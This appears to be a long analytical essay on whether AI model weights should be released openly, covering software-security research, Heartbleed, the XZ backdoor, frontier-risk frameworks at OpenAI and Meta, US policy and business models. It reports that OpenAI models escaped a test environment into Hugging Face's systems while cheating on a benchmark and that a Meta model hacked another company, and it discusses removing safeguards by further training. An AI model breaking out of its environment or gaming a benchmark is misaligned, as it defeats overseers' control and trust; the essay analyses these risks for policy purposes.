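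Raymond's evidence was that Linux had not collapsed under its own bugs, and that fetchmail, an email program he ran in the same way, received excellent reports from nearly 300 testers. This evidence is thin, and it concerns ordinary bugs, which people notice because the program stops doing what they want. A program can have a security hole and still work perfectly for everyone who uses it as intended. A 2015 study by Felivel Camilo, Andrew Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 security vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The two were only weakly associated, and the files with the highest density of bugs were not the files with the highest density of vulnerabilities. So having many users does not reliably expose security holes, and somebody has to look for them deliberately.

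Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee that outsiders will examine them. Schneier (2020) pointed out in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* that the availability of open code for security evaluation does not mean anyone has evaluated it. He later signed the 2023 joint statement, and the two positions are compatible if openness is necessary for scrutiny but does not replace it.

### Why openness might cancel out

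Attackers can read open code too. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally, so it makes no difference to security in the long run. He derived this from a model of how testing improves software.

Testers find the most frequent bugs first. After a million hours of testing, they have removed most of the bugs that cause a failure more often than once in a million hours. The remaining bugs are rarer, so the time between failures grows roughly in proportion to the time spent testing. Engineers had seen this in practice. For a large system to run for 100,000 hours between failures, they had to test it for at least that long.

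The mathematics takes a few lines. Suppose a bug causes failures at a rate of *ε* per hour. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* hours of random testing is *e*^(−*εt*). Suppose also that rare bugs outnumber common ones, so that the number of bugs with a rate near *ε* is proportional to *K*/*ε*, where *K* is larger for worse code. Anderson's appendix gives reasons to expect roughly this distribution in large programs. To get the failure rate after *t* hours, multiply each bug's rate by its chance of having survived and add up the results:

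∫ *ε* × (*K*/*ε*) × *e*^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*

Now suppose the developer hides the source code, which makes every bug *λ* times harder to find. If only attackers had this handicap, they would find holes at a rate of *K*/(*λt*), and secrecy would pay. But if testers have the same handicap, *t* hours of their work achieve only what *t*/*λ* hours would have achieved with the source. More bugs survive, and the attackers' rate becomes:

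(1/*λ*) × *K*/(*t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*

The two *λ*s cancel because the attackers search more slowly but the program contains proportionately more bugs. Anderson's 2005 restatement, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, gives the example of bugs that become five times harder to find. Testers then need nearly an hour to find what used to take ten minutes, but 10,000 hours of testing still produces a program that survives about 10,000 hours of attack under the same conditions.

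Anderson thought a closed developer would usually gain only a temporary advantage from its own staff being able to read the source. Dozens of employees may test a commercial product for months, but it then goes out to tens of thousands of outside testers, who soon contribute most of the total effort, even if each is a hundred times less effective than an employee.

The same algebra covers cases in which openness helps one side more than the other. If it makes attackers *a* times faster and defenders *d* times faster, the attackers' rate becomes (*a*/*d*) × *K*/*t*, and openness improves security only if *d* is larger than *a*. Anderson never claimed that the two are equal in practice. His result assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random and that someone fixes each one immediately. He compared it to the economic theorem that all well-behaved auctions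 raise the same revenue. Real auctions raise very different amounts, but the theorem is useful because designers can use it to identify which conditions to check.

He listed many ways in which real systems depart from the ideal. These are some of the most important for AI models:

| Departure from the ideal | Which it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers take more care over code that strangers will read | Openness | The program starts with fewer faults, so *K* is smaller |
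| Users of open systems report problems more readily | Openness | Each hour of use counts for more as testing |
| Companies ignore reports they can keep quiet | Openness | Outsiders can publish the fault or write the fix themselves |
| A researcher publishes a new kind of attack | Secrecy, for a while | Attackers can search open code for places where it works |
| Volunteers avoid dull components | Secrecy | Attackers can concentrate on code that nobody has checked |
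| Faults resemble one another | Either | One discovery leads to many, for whichever side makes it |

Anderson had himself seen companies ignore reports. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing internally about which department was to blame. He also cites a study in which IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. His example of related faults comes from the cash-machine industry, where banks had relied for about 20 years on an obscure type of security processor. Secrecy had delayed the discovery of its faults without reducing their number. After researchers published the first attacks on it in 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

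Another of his points is worse for defenders, and it applies to both open and closed systems. If a program has a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, then together they cause a failure about every thousand hours. An attacker therefore needs roughly a thousand hours to find a way in. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand of the bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about one in a thousand. When bugs are that plentiful, testers can find a large number of them and still barely hinder the attacker.

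Eric Rescorla, whose work Anderson discusses, concluded that publishing and fixing such faults might do more harm than good, because the patched program gets only slightly harder to attack while every unpatched copy becomes trivially easy to attack. His conclusion depends on attackers rarely finding the same fault by themselves, but research on the operating system OpenBSD suggests that rediscovery is more common than he thought.

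### The security record of open software

If openness gave a large advantage to either side, it should show up in comparisons of similar programs. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared eight open programs with nine closed ones. He took the published vulnerabilities from a US government database as it stood in January 2009, then checked by hand which of them had received a patch by the end of February. For four types of program he had one direct rival on each side:

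| Type | Closed program | Unpatched | Open program | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7 | 49 of 74 (66%) | Firefox 2 | 34 of 167 (20%) |
| Email | Outlook Express 6 | 15 of 23 (65%) | Thunderbird 1 | 6 of 110 (5%) |
| Web server | IIS 5 | 40 of 83 (48%) | Apache 2 | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Office software | Microsoft Office 2003 | 4 of 99 (4%) | OpenOffice 2 | 4 of 19 (21%) |

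Among the 17 programs, the median open one had 17.6% of its vulnerabilities unpatched, compared with 30.4% for the median closed one. Highly severe vulnerabilities made up 30% of the total in the median open program and 46% in the median closed one. But the difference in severity was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), and Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy mattered more than whether its code was open.

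A comparison of 17 programs can detect only large differences, so openness may still have a moderate advantage. It may also have none, because Microsoft made six of the nine closed programs, and its neglect of its browser and email program accounts for much of the gap. Microsoft patched Office better than the OpenOffice project patched its rival, and Apple and Oracle left few vulnerabilities unpatched in their closed products. The more persuasive finding for openness is that, by Schryen's figures, no open program left more than about a quarter of its vulnerabilities unpatched. This is consistent with outsiders stepping in when a vendor neglects a program. Schryen also found that people kept reporting new vulnerabilities at a steady rate for years in 12 of the 17 programs, so neither kind of program seemed to be running out of them.

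Other researchers have asked whether code in an open project is safer when more people work on it. Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009) studied the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system as distributed by the company Red Hat. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. In 2010 they added two projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as files changed by fewer.

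These figures are limited evidence against Linus's Law because they concern people who edit code, while Raymond's argument is mostly about people who examine it. Important and complicated files also attract more editors and more attackers. A 2014 study on the RIT list, by Meneely and seven colleagues, examined 159,254 code reviews in Chromium and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviewers had missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes. Teams probably send their security specialists to the riskiest files, so the real benefit of experience may be larger than the study found. For AI models, this suggests counting the qualified people who examine a model rather than its downloads.

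More recent work shows how long a fault can last in code that anyone may read. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs from the fix back to the change that introduced them. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average. Half lasted less than about eight months, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. Only 158 had an identifier in the standard catalogue of security vulnerabilities, so the figures describe bugs in general. One bug that slowly leaked memory lasted 19 years, although a developer could reproduce it by running a test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. Consistent with Anderson's worry about components that volunteers find dull, bugs lasted longer in the less popular parts of the kernel, averaging 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, compared with 1.4 years in graphics code.

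Qu found that the share of bugs fixed within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. The 0% is probably an artefact, because the method only detects fixes in which the developer named the faulty change, and that practice became more common later. Some of the improvement is likely to be real, and Qu attributes it largely to automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail. Qu also built an AI model that caught 92.2% of the bug-introducing changes in a test set from 2024 and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. Such tools reduce the need for many human volunteers, but attackers can also run them on open code, so Anderson's question of which side gains more still applies.

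Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee users a prompt fix. Przymus and Rykaczewski (2026) found that a kernel vulnerability's severity had almost no bearing on how long it waited for a patch. The age of the kernel version was a better predictor. Developers fixed newer versions sooner and left vulnerabilities in older ones unresolved. None of these kernel studies includes a closed system for comparison, so they can't show that secrecy would have worked better. They do show that many bugs in one of the world's most closely watched open projects are not "shallow".

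### Heartbleed and the XZ backdoor

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. A programmer had left out a check on a message's length, so anyone could ask a server for up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Two years later, a Google engineer and a team at the security company Codenomicon independently found the fault, and the public learned of it in April 2014.

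The missing check that caused Heartbleed had been visible in OpenSSL's source code all along. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, on why nobody saw it: "the eyeballs weren't really looking." A handful of people maintained OpenSSL on very little money, while companies that depended on it assumed that others had checked it. The Linux Foundation responded with a programme to support neglected projects like it. Heartbleed is good evidence that openness doesn't produce scrutiny by itself. But it does little to support secrecy, because outsiders eventually found the fault.

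The XZ case is closer to a success. XZ is a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way in for anyone who held a secret key. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoor reached the stable versions of Linux that most organisations run.

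Freund could trace the problem into another project's code because that code was open, whereas a customer of a closed product would probably have had to complain to the vendor about slow logins. But he hadn't been reviewing XZ. He was following up a small oddity that most people would have ignored, and nobody can plan on that. Openness had also helped the attacker, who gained access to the project by volunteering to work on it.

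Jia Tan had taken care to hide the backdoor from anyone who did review the code. The harmful part was in compressed test files, which look like noise and which nobody reads. The instructions for unpacking it were in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally look. A model's weights are more like those test files than like source code, because they also look like noise to a reader.

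### Where models differ from software

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, accepts that open source works well for operating systems. But he told Wired (quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review) that AI models are fundamentally different because people can't scrutinise them in the same way. He is right about the weights, but the programs that run a model are ordinary software, so the evidence above applies to them directly.

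A competent programmer can look at the right page of OpenSSL and see that a check is missing, but no one can read a model's weights and tell how it will answer a question. Outsiders have to run experiments, and API access is enough for many of them. So having the weights may not make it much easier to find faults that show up in ordinary answers, and for those faults Anderson's *λ* is close to 1. The weights should help most with faults that appear only after a rare trigger, or that researchers can detect only by measuring what happens inside the model.

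Most open-weight models would count as closed systems in Anderson's comparison. His outside testers had a working copy of a program and could give it any input, but they couldn't see its source code. People who download a model without its training data and code are in much the same position, although they can fine-tune the model far more easily than they could rewrite a compiled program. Supporters of open weights who cite the record of open-source software are relying on software whose source people could read, and few AI releases offer anything equivalent.

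Anderson's model also requires a consistent definition of a bug. Programmers agree that leaking memory is a fault, but people disagree about how an AI model should behave. In his Meta essay, Zuckerberg complains that a leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school because it treated standardised testing as unethical. He regards this as a failure of alignment, while others might want a model to refuse some requests on ethical grounds. A model that explains how a piece of malware works is useful to both defenders and attackers of a network. Outsiders can report thousands of such behaviours without agreeing on which the developer should change.

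Fixing a model also differs from fixing conventional software. The kernel bug that survived for 19 years needed only one extra condition in the code. A model has no single line to correct, because each behaviour depends on a great many weights that also affect other behaviours. The developer usually has to train the model further, which can change other behaviour and leave the original fault in place for prompts worded differently. Raymond's law, that the fix will be obvious to someone, may therefore not hold for models, however good the bug report.

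The comparison is weakest where the person running the model is the attacker. A company that used OpenSSL was at risk from Heartbleed, so it had good reason to install the corrected version. Similarly, some model faults harm the user, and a hospital whose assistant suggests wrong doses will want a better one. But someone who is using a model to write malware has no reason to replace a copy that works, so Zuckerberg's point that people can easily upgrade to the most secure version doesn't apply. In Anderson's terms, nobody removes the faults that testers find in that copy, so more testing doesn't make it safer, and its owner can still read whatever the testers publish. Outside scrutiny therefore helps more with faults that users want fixed than with safeguards they are trying to defeat.

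## The case for holding back the most capable models

Few people who argue for keeping the strongest models closed object to open weights in general. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the fullest early statement of this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open-source development had brought large net benefits in software and in most of AI, but they expected that some models would soon be able to do enough harm, if released, to outweigh those benefits. They thought developers should not publish such models, at least initially. They wanted developers to assess each model's risks first and, where the risks were too high, to seek the benefits of openness in other ways, such as structured access.

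### What a developer gives up

The central argument is that a company can watch for misuse and stop it when it runs a model on its own servers, but loses both abilities once it publishes the weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He still holds this view. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, from July 2026, calls Anthropic the clearest public sceptic of frontier open-weight models and reports his argument that such models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights.

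Anthropic's safeguards depend on keeping control of the weights. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It therefore added filters that check conversations as they happen, and tightened security around the weights because a thief could run the model without the filters. Anyone who downloads an open model can likewise run it without filters. The refusals a developer trains into a model are a weak substitute, because people who have the weights can train the refusals away for far less than the model cost to build.

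A developer also has to judge an open model before releasing it, although people may use it for years afterward. Over those years, computing gets cheaper and outsiders write better software for connecting models to tools, so the same weights can do more than they could at release. If a company underestimates a closed model, it can add safeguards when it notices.

Many kinds of harm from a released model can be at least partly repaired. A bank can refund a victim of fraud, and a company can rebuild its systems after an attack. But an engineered disease would keep spreading after the developer understood its mistake, and no later fix to the model would bring back the people it killed. The case for holding back the most capable models is therefore strongest for a small number of extreme harms, and much weaker for spam or bad advice.

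A short calculation shows why irreversibility matters so much here. Suppose a developer can publish a model now, or wait a few months and learn whether it is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that it is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do, *B* the benefit of having it public after the wait, and *b* the extra benefit of publishing immediately. Publishing now is worth *b* + *B* − *pH* on average. Waiting, and then publishing only if the model proves safe, is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. Waiting is better when:

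*p*(*H* − *B*) > *b*

If *B* is 100 times *b* and *H* is 1,000 times *b*, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds about one in 900. A developer that waits can still publish later, but it can't withdraw a model after publishing it. This result assumes that waiting reveals the danger. If the developer would learn nothing from months of closed use, or if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, the developer loses *b* by waiting and gains very little.

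The same reasoning applies to a model that does damage without anyone asking it to. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that a Meta model had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay came out. A developer with the only copy of such a model can shut it down, but these incidents show that closed models can also do harm. The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Zuckerberg's essay for treating AI safety as a matter of who has power when companies are already struggling to control their own systems. His balance-of-power argument does not address that problem, since giving everyone a model does not help anyone control it.

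Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the debate over open weights. Axios observed that companies' positions on open weights tend to match how they make money, and that Anthropic was preparing to go public. This interest is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't explain why researchers and campaigners with no model to sell make the same argument.

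### Control AI's reply to Zuckerberg

In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg expected governments and large companies to contain deliberate misuse because they have more computing power than criminals. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, disputed this in comments to Time the week the essay appeared. With catastrophic dangers, he said, "offense needs only to get lucky once", whereas defenders have to succeed every time. It can take years to get people a treatment for a virus that can kill within days.

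Miotti's example is a good one because computing power doesn't help much with the slow parts of the response. A government with a thousand times an attacker's computing power might design a vaccine sooner, but it would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Zuckerberg's argument is more plausible in fields where defenders can act much faster.

They also disagreed about theft. Zuckerberg wrote that most technology companies could not stop China from stealing their weights, so a policy of closed models would mainly deprive start-ups and universities. Miotti answered that Zuckerberg's solution was "to just give it to them for free". If a hostile state will get the weights anyway, publishing them helps that state little. But a spy agency that steals a model has reason to keep it secret, whereas a public release also gives it to criminals and small groups who could not have stolen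 it. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore stronger against fears about China than against fears about terrorism.

Zuckerberg was relying on large actors to police small ones. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected that some large actors are authoritarian states. He added that cyberattacks and disinformation are more dangerous to countries with new institutions and few resources, which are also least able to outspend an attacker.

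### Marginal risk

The main reply to all these arguments is that the risk of releasing a model depends on how much harm the release would add, not on everything the model could do. Zuckerberg made a simple version of this reply in 2024. According to Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, he wrote that the starting point should be whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people can quickly find through Google.

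Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They did not deny that open models are different. They listed the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor use among the properties that set open models apart. But they argued that anyone who calls a release dangerous should work through six steps:

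1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, against whom, and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add after allowing for those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added harm.
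6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of their examples was making fake intimate images of real people without their consent. The threat is that someone uses a downloaded image model to do this to a classmate, a former partner or a celebrity. The risk existed before these models, because people made such images with photo-editing software, but that took skill and time. Existing defences mostly act after the harm, when a victim asks a website to remove an image or goes to the police.

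Open models do badly on the fourth step, marginal risk, because they let people with no editing skill make convincing images in large numbers, without the filters that closed image services use. The fifth step is about defences. Developers can't recall the models, so new defences have to target the distribution of the images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The main uncertainty is how many of these images people would have made with other tools. The marginal risk is still substantial, so the method is not just a way of excusing releases.

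For most other threats, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues thought the research was too limited to show how large the marginal risk was. Earlier studies had covered different subsets of the six steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of the disagreement. A study that shows a model giving dangerous information, for example, covers the fourth step only if it compares the answer with what a search engine or a textbook provides.

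A weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that the answer depends on the baseline. A model may give attackers far more help than a search engine does but almost no more than another open model does. If developers compare each release only with the last one, small additions can accumulate without anyone having to justify the total. If every release made attackers 5% more capable, fifteen releases would more than double their capability, although each developer could accurately call its own contribution small. A fixed baseline, such as the world before capable AI, avoids this problem. But it can also lead a company to withhold a model without protecting anyone, because people can already download an equally capable one.

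### US policy on open weights

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published the study in July 2024. The NTIA compared the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technology, and concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions. But it did not rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the evidence crossed them, possibly by limiting access to some models.

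The NTIA thus accepted marginal risk as the right measure but did not accept that it would stay low. The problem with its plan is that the government would be acting on evidence about models that were already public, so a restriction would affect only later releases.

Since then, policy has moved towards encouraging releases. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. Following marginal-risk reasoning, it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, having already revoked the order that called for the NTIA study. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as valuable to American influence abroad and left developers to decide whether to release their models.

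By the summer of 2026, the argument in Washington was mostly about Chinese models. They had improved quickly and become popular with American users, and Axios reported that the administration was debating how to respond. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly supported open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models. That July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies to seek regulatory support for open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". By 21 October, federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek's models, according to TechCentral.ie.

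Restrictions like these can stop American agencies and companies from relying on a Chinese supplier, but they can't keep the weights from someone who wants to misuse them, which is what worries Amodei. Chinese releases also weaken the case for holding back American models of similar ability. The best Chinese open model is about three months behind the closed frontier, so an American company that withholds a model only delays public access to that level of capability. The value of withholding it then depends on what defenders can do during the delay. Alexandr Wang takes the competitive argument further. Kitson reports that he expects developers in China to build on Muse Spark Open and regards that as a good outcome.

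### OpenAI's worst-case test

No law decides the matter, so developers apply their own rules. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, together with the study *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The study assumes that somebody will remove the safeguards, and estimates how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a capable adversary trained it further for harm. OpenAI trained its own versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with other open and closed models.

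Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both fields, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its rules require special safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the capabilities available in biology, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss.

An important strength of this reasoning is that it would still hold if every safeguard were removed. Comparing the model with o3 shows how dangerous it is in absolute terms, and comparing it with open models shows what its release would add. But the study measures only what OpenAI's own staff could make the model do in 2025, and later users have better tools. The approach also offers no way to release the weights of a model above the High threshold. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss,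 OpenAI had begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, and it has relied on safeguards for such models. A company that strictly followed the gpt-oss reasoning would not release their weights.

### Meta's thresholds

Meta published a later version of a model that it had rated as high risk before safeguards were applied. Its rules, set out in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In each field, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and tests how much a model would contribute. In one scenario, small groups without much skill become able to do complex chemical or biological work.

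An outcome must meet four criteria to be on Meta's list. Meta must be able to simulate a plausible route to it, it must be catastrophic, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's open release does not remove an outcome from the list. On this point, Meta's written rules are stricter than a marginal-risk test that counts other open models.

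Meta first rates the model without its safeguards:

| Rating | What it means | What Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | No specific safeguards against these scenarios |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a scenario | Release only once tested safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
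| Critical | Continued development could itself contribute substantially, or a release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk for the kind of release it plans | The same condition for release, and further development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels |

The phrase about the kind of release matters for open weights because Meta might be able to manage a danger in its own app but not in a model that anyone can download. The same model could therefore be high risk as a closed product and critical as an open one.

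In April 2026 Meta rated the first Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, meaning it could not rule out that a public release would materially contribute to its threat scenarios (*Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*). It rated the other two fields "moderate or lower". After adding safeguards, Meta lowered the chemical and biological rating to the same level and released the model only inside Meta AI, its chatbot. A June variant, also limited to Meta AI, kept the same safeguards, which Meta again judged adequate (*Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, 2026).

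Those safeguards were refusals of dangerous requests, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Only the refusals could go with downloaded weights, and even the refusal scores don't transfer directly. Meta's reported refusal score of 98.0% on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology requests, is for the deployed system, which can include filters outside the model. People who download the weights can leave those filters out.

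### How Meta cleared Muse Spark Open

Meta justified publishing Muse Spark Open in October by citing the additional safety training and a finding that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement gives no risk rating for any field, but it refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report. By then Meta was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the thresholds may have changed since April.

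A rating that depends on safeguards can justify publishing weights only if the safeguards still work when someone tries to remove them. Meta says it tests for this. According to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the same standards apply to open, API and closed releases. Under Meta's framework, testers of a closed model consider attackers who can only send it cleverly worded prompts, but for an open model they must also consider attackers who can change its behaviour by training it further. When Meta is considering releasing weights, it also trains the model in the relevant field to estimate how capable it could become.

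This is the right test in principle, and close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But OpenAI reported a low level of capability with the safeguards removed, whereas Meta emphasised in October that the safeguards were strong. If the published model's capability would still be "high" without them, its safety depends entirely on how well they hold up under further training, and refusal rates on ordinary prompts are weak evidence of that.

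The example refusal rates in Meta's framework are not reassuring for open weights. To be acceptable for external release, a model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of the attackers' requests and still pass. Monitoring might catch someone who kept trying in Meta's own app, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy, so an attacker can repeat a request until it works. These rates are only examples, and Meta may have required much higher ones for Muse Spark Open.

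On a marginal-risk view, publishing Muse Spark Open probably added little risk, whether or not its safeguards hold. Meta did not make this argument in its announcement, and its "net new" criterion would make the argument awkward, but its April figures give it some support. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the bottlenecks that someone planning a chemical or biological attack would face. The best of them scored 56.3 on biological threats, against Muse Spark's 50.0. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. So on two of the three tests, the public could already download a model at least as capable as the one Meta had rated "high". By October, Chinese models stronger than Muse Spark Open were also in general use.

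Before safeguards, the October model may also have been less dangerous in biology than the April one, perhaps because Meta had removed hazardous material from its training data. That would be better evidence for release than a high refusal rate, since further training can't simply uncover knowledge the model never had. The smaller Muse Glimmer is an easier case because a model of 30 billion weights can do less. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower".

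Under the framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk approves releases, so the decision is made inside the company that builds the models. The board's new power over the safety criteria is a further check, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the board would also be able to review whether releases met those criteria.

Meta has not committed to publishing every model that passes. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It has kept Muse Wonder closed and, Kitson notes, has released no performance data for it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta is holding Wonder back because it is dangerous or because it is worth more as a closed product.

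## How giving a model away is expected to pay

A company that releases a model's weights gives up the simplest way to earn money from it, charging for every use, but still has to recover the cost of training. Economists studied this problem in ordinary software long before language models. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews their work and finds that they mostly explain the practice as a way to sell complements.

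### Selling what the model runs on

Nvidia has the most obvious reason to want free models, because anyone who runs one needs chips. By January 2026, more than 500 technical staff were working on Nemotron, its family of open models. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents in charge of Nemotron, explained the reasoning in an interview recorded that month, Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. He said the work was "actually a business decision" rather than charity.

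Part of his reasoning explains why Nvidia builds models, whether or not it publishes them. A chip designer has to choose which calculations to speed up, and the right choice depends on details such as how precisely models store their numbers. Nvidia's customers spend a lot of money learning these details and keep them secret, so Nvidia trains its own models to find out. Kari Briski, another Nvidia vice-president, told the newsletter Big Technology that the work also informs the design of storage and networking. But Nvidia could learn all of this from models it kept to itself. It releases them because when more people build things with AI, it has a chance to sell more computers. For the same reason, it can give away training data and methods that a company living off its models would probably keep.

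Nvidia would also like a wider range of customers. Three direct customers supplied 54% of its revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026, although they may include distributors and cloud companies that buy on behalf of others. Some of the largest buyers, such as Amazon and Google, also design their own chips. A custom chip suits a few stable models better than thousands of different ones, so 鲍 argues in *英伟达开源战略升级*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Nvidia is safest when many organisations run many kinds of model. 鲍 sums up the strategy as free models and paid computing. It only works if the open models are good, because a customer such as a bank won't buy machines to run a model that is far behind the closed ones.

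Nvidia is betting that open models will increase use of its GPUs. It paid $6 billion to license technology from the AI company Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers, according to Liang (2026), in *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage*. If Nvidia kept half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would need $12 billion in extra sales to recover that money. In December 2026 Nvidia launched Nemotron 4 Super and urged customers to "own your own intelligence". Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, linked the launch to falling chip rental prices in Asia and thought Nvidia now wanted customers to run models on their own machines. Nvidia also announced open models and tools for finance, robotics, self-driving cars and healthcare at the same time, which is consistent with wanting a wider range of customers.

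Nvidia can't keep the whole benefit of its releases, because people can run the same weights on AMD's chips. It also profits when people run Chinese open models on its hardware, though it paid nothing to train them. A company that sells a complement to a free product does best when someone else pays to make that product. It should pay for a free model itself only if it has a large share of the complement's market and doubts that others will keep supplying good ones.

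Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, hopes to make money from its open models by renting out computers. Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* reports a 2026 speech in Dubai in which the company's chairman said that companies that only develop models find it hard to make money from open ones. Alibaba also runs a cloud, so it can earn from people who train and build with Qwen, its family of models.

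Alibaba's results for the third quarter of 2026 are compatible with this. Revenue from its AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in a year, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that this business made an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan. But the division that develops Qwen and runs its apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, about three times its loss a year earlier, so together the two lost about 1.7 billion yuan. Neither figure isolates the effect of open weights. Alibaba blamed the larger loss partly on the cost of running its own Qwen app, and many of its cloud customers would have needed computers even if Qwen had been closed.

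### Standards, outside engineers and rivals' prices

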